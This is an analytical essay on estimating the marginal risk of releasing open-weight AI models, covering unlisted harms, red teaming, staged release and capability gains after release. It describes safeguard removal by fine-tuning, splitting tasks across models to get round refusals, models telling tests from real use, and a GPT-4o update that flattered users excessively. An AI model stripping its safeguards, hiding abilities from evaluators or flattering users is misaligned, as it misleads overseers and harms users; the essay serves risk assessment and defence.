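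Assessors can also revise a list when they learn of a new harm. This is the strongest reply for closed models. OpenAI, for example, changed its detection methods for GPT-3 as new kinds of misuse appeared. For an open-weight model, a revised list improves the assessment of the next release but leaves the last one in circulation. Stability AI updated Stable Diffusion in November 2022 to stop it making explicit images, but Fortune (2023) noted that users could get round the change because the company publishes its code. They could also keep using an older version. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. In their analysis of sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues write that people will go on misusing models already released, even if future ones have robust safeguards.

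Revision still helps the people who run hosting sites and social networks, because they can act on a harm once someone has named it. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed to make photorealistic images of minors. The site's rules on adults were looser, and a model of a real woman could stay up without her consent as long as the sample pictures were not explicit.

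## How can an assessment allow for harms nobody has listed?

Revising a list of threats helps with the next release but does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, so an assessor needs to allow for missing harms before release. Nuclear engineers also faced the problem of incomplete lists. In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, which listed ways a nuclear power plant could fail and estimated how often each would happen. Critics replied that no such list could be complete and that they worried about the accidents it left out.

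### A row for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, answered the critics by building incompleteness into the definition of risk. They treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each scenario s therefore comes with a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole table of N scenarios:

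R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They then add one more row, N + 1, for "other", which holds every scenario not already listed. This makes the list logically complete, and the critics' worry about things nobody has thought of becomes the question of what probability to give the extra row.

Kaplan and Garrick accept that the critics had found a real limit of risk analysis, but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the alternatives also have risks that nobody can list completely. The same is true of withholding an AI model. But the unlisted harms cancel out only if they are about equally large on both sides, which Kaplan and Garrick do not show. Marginal risk depends on how much the release adds to the unlisted harms under the baseline. The addition may be close to zero if a nearly identical model is already public, and much larger if the release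 is the first open-weight model with some new ability.

Kaplan and Garrick use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to put a probability on the extra "other" row. They point out that the evidence always includes the fact that nothing in this row has happened yet, because otherwise it would be on the list.

Suppose an assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that severe unlisted harms from open-weight models occur once every ten years on average, or once every thousand. (These rates are invented.) Suppose also that four years pass without one, which is roughly the time since Stable Diffusion came out. The chance of four quiet years is e^(−4/10), or about 0.67, at the higher rate and e^(−4/1000), or about 0.996, at the lower one. The probability that the higher rate is the true one becomes:

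0.67 / (0.67 + 0.996) ≈ 0.40

Four quiet years lower a starting guess of 50% only to 40%, while forty would lower it to about 2%. Nuclear analysts can pool decades of records from many similar plants. An assessor of AI models has only a few years of records, during which the models kept changing, so the result depends mostly on the starting guess.

A clean record in the "other" row is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because whenever an unlisted harm happens, the assessor moves it onto the list and the row's count returns to zero. If there were a thousand unlisted harms, each happening once in a thousand years on average, society would get about one surprise a year, yet every harm still in the "other" row would have a clean record. An assessor would learn more by counting how often past harms were unlisted when they happened.

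Damage is even harder to estimate, because the fact that something has never happened is no evidence of how bad it would be. Kaplan and Garrick do allow the assessor to express uncertainty about damage as a range, but that fact doesn't help to set the range.

Nearly four decades later, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He attributed much of this incompleteness to choice. He argued that analysts know how to include sabotage, accidents at several reactors at once and the loss of power and roads around a plant, but often leave them out because regulations don't require them. An assessor who has left out known threats like these should analyse them or admit the omission, and keep the "other" row for real unknowns.

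The list also depends on who draws it up and how. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) notes that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. A developer could therefore have two teams list threats separately. If the lists barely overlap, both teams are probably missing many threats.

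### Margins and layers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this problem completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about risks that the analysis does not account for. Its guidance, by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, treats known and unknown omissions differently. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is the kind of analysis that the Reactor Safety Study pioneered.)

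A known omission is something the analysts left out on purpose. They may not have modelled earthquakes at a particular plant, or they may have no agreed way to model the effects of ageing. Under the guidance, analysts can handle these omissions with a bounding analysis, in which they assume the worst outcome that experts find credible and check whether it would change the result. Assessors of an open-weight model could do this for commercial spam, which is missing from the 2024 list of misuse vectors. They might assume that the model doubles the amount of spam and that filters do not improve. If the release decision would stay the same, they don't need to study spam in detail.

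Nobody can bound a harm they have not thought of. NRC guidance states that no analysis, probabilistic or otherwise, can address unknown failure modes. Kaplan and Garrick disagree and would assign them a probability. The NRC relies instead on safety margins, layers of defence and monitoring, which might help whatever the cause turns out to be.

A safety margin is the difference between what engineers expect a system to face and what it can withstand. A pressure vessel that can take twice the expected pressure has some protection against anything that raises the pressure, including causes nobody foresaw, but no extra protection against failures that don't involve pressure. Likewise, a developer might release a model only if its score on a test of biological skills is well below the level judged dangerous. That margin gives some protection against unlisted ways of misusing biology, but none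 against an unlisted use of the model's ability to imitate voices.

The weak point is how to set the size of the margin. Under the guidance, staff ask for the least justification when the estimated risk is about a tenth of the limit or less, and for more as it gets closer to the limit. That factor of ten determines how closely staff review an application. It is not an estimate of how much risk unknown failures add, and the guidance gives no method for making one. Tse and colleagues want a wider margin for open-weight models than for closed ones, but they leave its size to an overall judgement.

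Layers of defence are useful because one may hold when another fails. If three barriers each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. Barriers inside an open-weight model are not independent, because fine-tuning can defeat several at once. It can remove refusals and also restore dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to make the model forget. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods of making models forget.

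Tse and colleagues argue that filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer because a user cannot reactivate what the model never learned. But the user can still give the filtered model the missing documents and ask for help with them. Barriers outside the model, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stay in place however much someone modifies the weights. However, they only stop harms that involve a step they check, and an unlisted harm may not involve any step that is checked.

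Monitoring works well for a power plant because the operator can notice an unexpected effect and reverse the change that caused it. Developers of open-weight models can rarely do either, so Tse and colleagues suggest watching indirect signs such as abuse of similar closed models, modified copies on public hosting sites, and incident reports that developers share with each other.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

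Past surprises can give a rough idea of how common future ones will be. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. Biologists use the Good-Turing estimate for undiscovered species, and it needs only two counts:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total items seen

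Suppose an assessor has records of 200 harmful uses of AI models. They fall into 30 kinds, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next harmful use will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%.

Of the 200 records, 12 are of a kind that appears in no other record. Each of these 12, or 6% of the total, would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 199. If the next harm comes about in the same way as the first 200, the chance that it is of a new kind should also be about 6%.

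This avoids the problem with the spotless record because it uses surprises that did happen. It is also a quick way to check a claim that a list is complete, since many one-off cases suggest that more surprises are coming.

The estimate depends on how the assessor sorts the records. If four of the one-off kinds are really variants of common ones, it drops to 8/200, or 4%. Sorting the records into finer categories would raise it. The estimate also depends on who collected the records. Investigators may report a strange new scam and ignore the thousandth ordinary one, which makes new kinds look more common than they are.

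The estimate has three deeper problems in this setting.

Unlike beetle species, attackers adapt to attempts to stop them. Suppose that 80 of the 200 records involve the same kind of scam, and that a new filter stops it completely. If those scammers all give up, the 12 one-off cases are now 12 out of 120 records, and the chance that the next harm is new rises to 10%. If they look for a way round the filter instead, the chance could be much higher, and the old records can't be used to estimate how much.

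People also modify open-weight models. They can remove the safeguards, train the model on new material and connect it to other tools. Records from chatbots with working safeguards only show what people did with those chatbots, so an assessor who uses them to estimate unseen harms from modified models is extrapolating from a different source of harm.

The third problem is that the estimate counts every harm equally, although a rare kind may be far more damaging. Suppose a harm of a known kind costs $10,000 on average, and that one in every thousand harms of a new kind costs $1 billion. (These figures are invented too.) For the next harm, the expected damage is:

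- from known kinds: 0.94 × $10,000 = $9,400
- from new kinds: 0.06 × 0.001 × $1 billion = $60,000

New kinds of harm make up only 6% of incidents but more than six-sevenths of the expected damage, even if all of them except the billion-dollar ones cost nothing. The records could easily include none of those billion-dollar harms, since there would be only about a 1% chance of finding even one among 12 one-off cases.

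### Testing without a list

In red teaming, people attack a system or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses. Developers usually tell the testers which dangers to look for. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends open-ended red teaming, in which the testers may go beyond the listed categories.

Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. An assessor might have assumed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon only with knowledge from its training. A model that can read a stack of scientific papers during a conversation could also use knowledge the user supplies. The harm was already on the list, but the method was new, so the assessor would have to redo the risk analysis and reconsider how much protection to expect from filtering the training data.

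They want both the developer's staff and outside testers to do this work, with enough expertise, time and access to the model. Developers should promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. Reviewers then sort the findings in stages, studying the most serious ones more closely, and a severe new risk gets its own full analysis. Most of the other preparation can happen before the developer finishes training the model, but this part has to wait until there is a model to test.

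Developers' commitments can be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer's policy at 10% for internal open-ended red teaming. The policy mentioned a "strong network" of expert testers who provide early insight into new abilities, but it did not commit them to looking for new areas of risk or for changes that would make a known risk worse.

For open-weight models, testers also need to be able to change the model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, but only to test two named threats. An open-ended test would give testers the weights and let them choose what to train the model for, or which other models and tools to combine it with.

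Even then, the testers would be looking mainly at the model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks harms that arise from interactions among models, users and their surroundings. They recommend also testing the wider system, with teams that include people who understand its social side. For example, a tester examining only the Stable Diffusion model could have discovered that it would make sexual images of celebrities, but would have been much less likely to foresee Civitai's library of ready-made add-ons.

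A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Suppose 300 people each spend one session with a model and none of them discovers a new harm. The true chance of a discovery could still be about 1% per session, since at that rate there is a 5% chance that 300 sessions would produce none. If a million users then had one session each, a 1% rate would mean around 10,000 discoveries. This assumes that the testers are as inventive and determined as the users, and that the model behaves the same way for both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

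### Releasing in stages

A developer can also let the public help find unlisted harms, starting with a weaker model or a smaller group of users. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with about 124 million parameters, because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

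OpenAI used the nine months to watch for misuse and to work with outside researchers. By November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done so. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. In a Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

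Nearly all the evidence from the staged release concerned harms that OpenAI had named in February. It included a direct measure of what one stage added to the last, but it revealed few new harms. Some of the more surprising discoveries were useful applications. In July, for example, TabNine released a version of GPT-2 that completed programmers' code.

OpenAI may have seen no misuse of GPT-2 because the model was not good enough to be worth misusing, because nine months was too short, or because people misused it on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see them. OpenAI's later surprises came from GPT-3, whose use it could monitor.

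A smaller version also cannot reveal uses that only a larger one makes possible. Rivals may release an equivalent of the larger model first. In August 2019 two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full GPT-2, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

Each stage of the GPT-2 release was irreversible. A developer can avoid this by widening access in stages and publishing no weights until the end. Tse and colleagues describe a 2026 example, the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Selected security organisations tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through an online service, and its developer, Z.AI, published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework that presents this as an example, and the account does not describe any new use or harm that the early stages revealed.

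Offering access to the full model before releasing its weights makes unlisted harms easier to find, because the developer can watch how people use the model while there is still time to change or withdraw it. The usage records would also allow a Good-Turing estimate with a known number of users. But anyone planning serious misuse has a reason to wait for the weights, when nobody will be watching and the safeguards will be easier to remove. Early access is therefore most informative about casual misuse.

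### What to write down

An assessor who uses all five methods gets different kinds of results and should not present them as if they were the same.

| Method | What it delivers | Possible entry (figures invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" row | A number, mostly a judgement | We give a 40% chance that severe unlisted harms occur about once a decade |
| Good-Turing estimate | A number, for frequency only | If nothing changes, about 6% of incidents will be of a new kind |
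| Margins and layers | A margin, with no calculated size | We release only if the biology score is below half the level we judge dangerous |
| Open-ended red teaming | A longer list | Testers found two new methods, and we have reassessed both |
| Staged release | A longer list, and evidence about threats already on it | Three months of supervised access revealed one new kind of fraud |

The assessor can use one entry to adjust another. If testers keep finding new methods until their last day, the assessor has reason to raise the probability in the "other" row and widen the margin. If they find nothing, the assessor can lower the probability a little, but only for uses that the testers had the skill, time and access to try. None of the five methods can show how severe an unlisted harm would be, so the assessor has to choose a worst case to plan for and explain the choice.

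## How should abilities discovered after release be counted?

An assessor can name the right threat and still underestimate the risk if the model turns out to be better at the task than anyone measured. A capability surprise is an ability that people discover only after the assessment or release.

OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. The larger of the two gpt-oss models was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

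For an open-weight model, the quantity that matters is therefore its lifetime capability, the most that anyone could do with it, by any method, at any time after release:

lifetime capability = the highest score over all the methods anyone could use

A tester tries only some of those methods, so the measured score cannot exceed the lifetime capability, leaving aside luck and scores inflated by memorised answers. Che, Casper and colleagues argue in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* that tests which only vary the input give a lower bound on how bad a model's behaviour can be. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who similarly told Canadian legislators in 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

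Many people download models from Hugging Face, which hosts more than 2 million models with 1.7 billion downloads in total, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). One release can also turn into many different models. The open-weight models newly tested for *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) included 90 from the family of one small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

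A model's abilities can be much greater later than on release day. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on long-form questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The model as released scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that stopped the refusals and improved its ability in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

### Where the surprises come from

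Some abilities are present at release but are found later by somebody else because elicitation was weak. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, and a tester may have too little time, too few training examples or the wrong instructions. The developer can reduce such surprises by putting more effort into elicitation before release.

Other abilities come from tools and training methods that appear after release. For example, Wallace and colleagues believe that the search company Perplexity built its Deep Research product on R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, either by connecting it to a web browser or by training it to use one. Developers can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet, but they can allow for such tools when they judge its risk.

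An attacker can also combine models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 paper by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, describes an attacker who splits a harmful task into parts, sends the difficult but innocent-looking ones to a capable closed model, and gives the rest to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. An open-weight model may be useful in the second role only because it doesn't refuse, so a test of its skill would miss the danger. Each new model released also adds possible combinations.

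A small improvement from any of these sources can have a large effect. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model must get every one right, with the same independent chance p at each step. It completes the attack with probability p¹⁰, which is about 11% when p is 80% and about 60% when p is 95%. A new tool that only made the model more careful could therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. If the attacker can notice and repeat failed steps, the success rate is higher to begin with and the tool raises it by less.

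### Can anyone forecast the gains?

Researchers first ran into this problem when they compared small models with larger ones. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers increase its size, data and computing power, but that particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. The paper also noted that nobody may know about an ability until someone happens to type an input that brings it out.

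In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden jump, for the same reason as in the ten-step attack. Many of the jumps become gradual improvements when the score gives partial credit.

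This helps with forecasting, since a tester who measures each step may see an ability coming. It is less reassuring about risk, because an attacker who needs all ten steps still sees the sudden jump in ability, even if the tester's scores for each step rise gradually.

That dispute is mainly about larger models, whereas after an open-weight release the model stays the same while everything around it can change. In 2023, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, reviewed ways to get this second kind of gain, such as better prompts and teaching a model to use tools. It estimated that for most of these techniques, a developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power in training to get the same improvement, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original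 training.

If a developer has a sister model trained with five times the computing power, that model's score could serve as a rough forecast of what the smaller one might reach after one such improvement. The gains varied a lot between tasks, though, and developers now build several of these techniques into their models before release, which may leave less for others to add.

More recent work has not produced a reliable method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says a practical theory for predicting new abilities in the most advanced models is still "elusive", and it lists whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless training data as an open question. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. They consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between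 now and 2030.

Some individual abilities seem to follow a pattern. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), internal signs that a model can tell a test from real use increase with model size along a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplies the measure by the same factor. This could help predict how the next, larger model will behave, but not what people will do with a model whose size is already fixed.

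More direct evidence would come from going back to old open-weight models. A developer could take several that came out two years ago, apply today's tools and training methods, and record how far each one's score has risen since its release. Suppose it does this for five models, and that the new model is no different in kind. Any of the six is then equally likely to show the largest gain, so there is a one in six chance that the new model will gain more than all five old ones did. With n old models the chance is:

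1 / (n + 1)

Getting it down to 5% would take nineteen old models. The calculation also assumes that techniques will improve as fast in the next two years as in the last two, and nobody knows whether they will. But it would give the developer an allowance based on evidence from older models, and outsiders could check it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In a study published on 5 August 2025, Wallace and colleagues criticized developers of recent open-weight models for estimating harm by reporting how often the models, as released, refused unsafe requests.

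OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could do substantial extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles in a coding environment. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

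The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. But the model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and by one point. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the team had created training material for that weakness.

The comparison with the other open-weight models was closer. On OpenAI's four tests, the trained gpt-oss was:

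- about level with Kimi K2 on the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down
- slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at finding mistakes in protocols
- within the margin of error of all three rivals on the long-form questions about biological threats
- clearly better than all three on a new test about troubleshooting experiments.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

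The training did little to improve performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3. On five harder tests, in which a model has to get through a simulated network, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also fitted a curve to the puzzle results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would hesitate to do so against a live system, where they might be noticed.

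They concluded that the marginal risk was small, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The study is strongest on weak elicitation, and covers the other two sources much less.

| Source of surprise | What the study tried | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Removing refusals, training for each field, repeated attempts | Larger and more varied sets of training examples |
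| Later tools and training | OpenAI's best training methods of 2025, with a basic browser and terminal | Richer tools, further pre-training, and anything invented since |
| Combination with other models | Other models helped only to prepare training examples | Having several models work on a task together |

OpenAI's internal methods were probably better than those most outsiders had in 2025, so the study may also have covered some methods that became common later. Its cyber results are less reassuring. The cyber model usually failed because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily or gave up too early, and only rarely because it lacked hacking knowledge. More hacking practice did not fix these problems, but better general-purpose software for running AI agents might, and programmers have strong commercial reasons to write it. Wallace and colleagues mention earlier research in which software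 that tracks a model's progress and assigns subtasks improved results.

The evidence on dangerous knowledge is also mixed. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model without that reduction. The team inferred that an attacker might gain little by putting the material back. They did not test this, and they list further pre-training among the changes that could have raised the scores.

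METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release (METR 2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent requests. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, and METR published its account under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text.

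The sixth was for clear criteria for what OpenAI calls "High" capability. In biology, this means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI told METR that it had set numerical thresholds in advance but did not share them. Outsiders know that gpt-oss scored around or below o3 and that OpenAI placed o3 below High, but they don't know how far below, so they cannot judge whether a gain of five points next year would matter.

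METR also pointed out a case that OpenAI's imagined attacker does not cover. A better-funded biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and an attacker with a small budget could then build on that version. This weakens any assessment that caps the model's future ability at what one attacker could pay for.

### How many developers test for this?

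In a RAND review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers largely designed existing evaluations for closed models, and that these evaluations fail to account for the risks particular to open weights. They propose four practices, which they call "proportional evaluation", and examine how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family's evaluation followed all four practices, and most followed none.

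A missing evaluation is not evidence that a model is dangerous. But the finding complicates estimates of marginal risk, because these models make up the open-weight baseline. If their developers never tried to elicit the models' full abilities, the baseline is probably higher than the published scores, and a new model adds less risk than it appears to.

Wallace and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained gpt-oss to its limits but did not do the same for its open-weight rivals. They acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals. The comparison therefore exaggerates what gpt-oss adds, which is a cautious error for the question they were asking. But the comparison is not cautious about the total danger, because it doesn't show how much an attacker could already do with DeepSeek R1 after a million dollars of further training.

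### Old models and a moving baseline

An old model's marginal risk can fall even as people discover new abilities in it, because other developers release better models and defenders fix weaknesses in the meantime.

In the invented example below, an attacker uses whichever available model is most likely to produce a working attack. Defences then stop some of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

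| All figures invented | Year of release | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks with the old model | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Working attacks with the best alternative | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of working attacks that defences stop | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Success if the old model is available | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Success if it is not | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| Marginal risk of the old model | 5 points | 2 points | 0 points |

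The old model more than doubles in ability over the two years, and its marginal risk falls to zero because attackers have something better. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, the release adds 50 successful attacks in the first year, 20 in the second and none in the third, for a total of 70. An assessor who assumed the first year's gap would last would predict 150.

Something like this has probably happened to gpt-oss. By 2026, Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the risky tasks it received, according to tests by the non-profit SaferAI described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An attacker who can run GLM-5.2 has little reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss.

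The last column of the table also shows the drawback of a post-AI baseline. The old model adds nothing by then, but attackers succeed 18% of the time, up from 10% in the year of release. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Release rules based on parity with existing models have the same weakness.

The baseline can also include models built from the old model itself. Suppose the best alternative one year after release is a retrained copy of the old model. Without the release, the best alternative would have produced working attacks only 15% of the time. Defences stop 60% of those, leaving a 6% success rate. The release then adds 14 − 6 = 8 points in that year, not the 2 shown in the table, and its marginal risk has risen since the first year. An assessor therefore has to compare the release with a world in which nobody could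 have built on it.

Defences improve only as fast as people install them, and until they do, a published fix can help attackers more than users. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates.

How much a newly discovered ability adds to a model's marginal risk depends on whether other models gain it too. A better browser tool may help all open-weight models about equally, which would raise the total risk but barely change the gap between two similar models. An ability that only one model has, perhaps because of unusual training data, adds directly to that model's marginal risk until a competing model gains it.

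A developer can allow for both possibilities by estimating marginal risk at several dates, such as the day of release and one and two years later. For each date, it would apply the same expected improvements to its own model and to the alternatives, and state the total risk it expects separately. The later estimates will be less certain and need wider ranges, but they are still better than carrying the release-day score forward, which assumes that nobody will discover new abilities.

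## How can uncertainty about marginal risk be put into words or numbers?

In step six, the assessor states assumptions about how the technology will develop, how quickly attackers will adapt to it, and how well new defences will work. For example, an assessor who expects models to become much cheaper to run should also expect scammers to use them on a larger scale.

Kapoor and colleagues do not prescribe a format for stating uncertainty, and they use short lists in their own two worked cases. Their low-risk judgement for automated vulnerability discovery assumes that defenders have better access to the best tools and will invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. For sexual images made without consent, they note that even if some platforms moderate the images, people can move to smaller, anonymous or encrypted ones. Readers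 can learn from these lists what to watch for, but not how likely each assumption is to fail or how much the risk would change if it did.

### Five formats

Suppose an assessor estimates that the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1.0% without a release and 1.3% with it, so the release adds 0.3 percentage points. The assessor could describe the uncertainty about that increase in at least five ways.

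| Format | Example (all figures invented) | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Listed assumption | We assume that most users install security fixes within a month | How likely the assumption is to fail |
| Verbal confidence level | We have moderate confidence that the release adds little risk | What "moderate" and "little" mean |
| Interval | We are 90% sure that the release changes the risk by between −0.1 and +0.7 points | Which unknowns make the interval wide |
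| Probability | There is an 87% chance that the release adds some risk | How much risk it adds |
| Sensitivity test | If fixes take six months instead of one, the release adds 0.9 points instead of 0.3 | How likely a six-month delay is |

Words are the easiest way to express uncertainty, but they are also the hardest to check. Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that ruling out the next level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible". "Cannot rule out" is an honest phrase, but one reader may take it to mean a 1% chance and another a 40% chance. Organisations that must use words can reduce this problem by defining them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "likely" only for a probability of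 at least 66%.

A probability can also mislead if the assessor does not say what it refers to. In this example, 1.3% is the estimated chance of an attack with the release, while the 87% in the table is the assessor's confidence in a conclusion about the release. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the distinction with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and has been wrong one time in twenty. The forecaster can be 95% confident in the prediction, and that figure describes how reliable the forecasting is. Likewise, an AI developer could have high or low confidence in an estimate that a risk is small.

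Sensitivity tests are especially useful to readers who disagree with the assessor. If assuming that fixes take six months barely changes the answer, readers don't have to agree on how fast people install them. The assessor should also change some assumptions at the same time, because slow fixes and cheaper models might together add more risk than the separate tests suggest.

All five formats can be applied to the threats named in the analysis, but used this way, none of them accounts for completeness uncertainty, which is the chance that the analysis is missing scenarios.

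### Why the errors partly cancel

The interval in the table is narrower than it would be if the assessor's two estimates were independent. Marginal risk is the difference between them, so an error that affects both can cancel out.

Take the baseline estimate of 1.0% a year and give it a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, which is roughly the typical size of its error. Give the estimate of 1.3% with the release a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation of the difference is:

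√(0.5² + 0.6² − 2 × ρ × 0.5 × 0.6)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together.

| Correlation between the errors | Estimated addition | Standard deviation | Chance that the release adds any risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 points | 0.78 points | about 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 points | 0.26 points | about 87% |

The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors were uncorrelated, the 90% interval would run from about −1.0 to +1.6 points, and the assessor could conclude almost nothing about the release. A correlation of 0.9 narrows it to the interval in the table.

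A high correlation is plausible because the two estimates often depend on the same unknowns. An assessor may not know how many people want to carry out the attack, how good the police are at stopping them, or how much damage an attack would do. Someone who overestimates the number of attackers will overestimate the risk both with and without the release.

But shared errors do not always cancel completely. If there are really twice as many attackers as the assessor thought, the two risks become 2.0% and 2.6%, so the release adds 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.3, though the ratio is still 1.3. Errors that multiply both risks by the same factor cancel out of the ratio but not the difference, and errors that add the same amount to both do the reverse. An assessor should therefore report both the difference and the ratio, especially when the number of attackers is a guess. Errors about the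 model itself, such as how much later tools will improve it, affect only the estimated risk with the release, so they do not cancel out of either measure.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. His baseline is 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI systems enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack, his estimate would rise to 1.0% without new safeguards, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%.

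The overlap between the two intervals does not imply that AI may make no difference, because Righetti uses the same figures in both scenarios for the number of people in each group, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, and the chance that an attack "takes off" into an epidemic. If attacks take off 40% of the time instead of his central estimate of 20%, both risks roughly double and the second is still about seven times the first.

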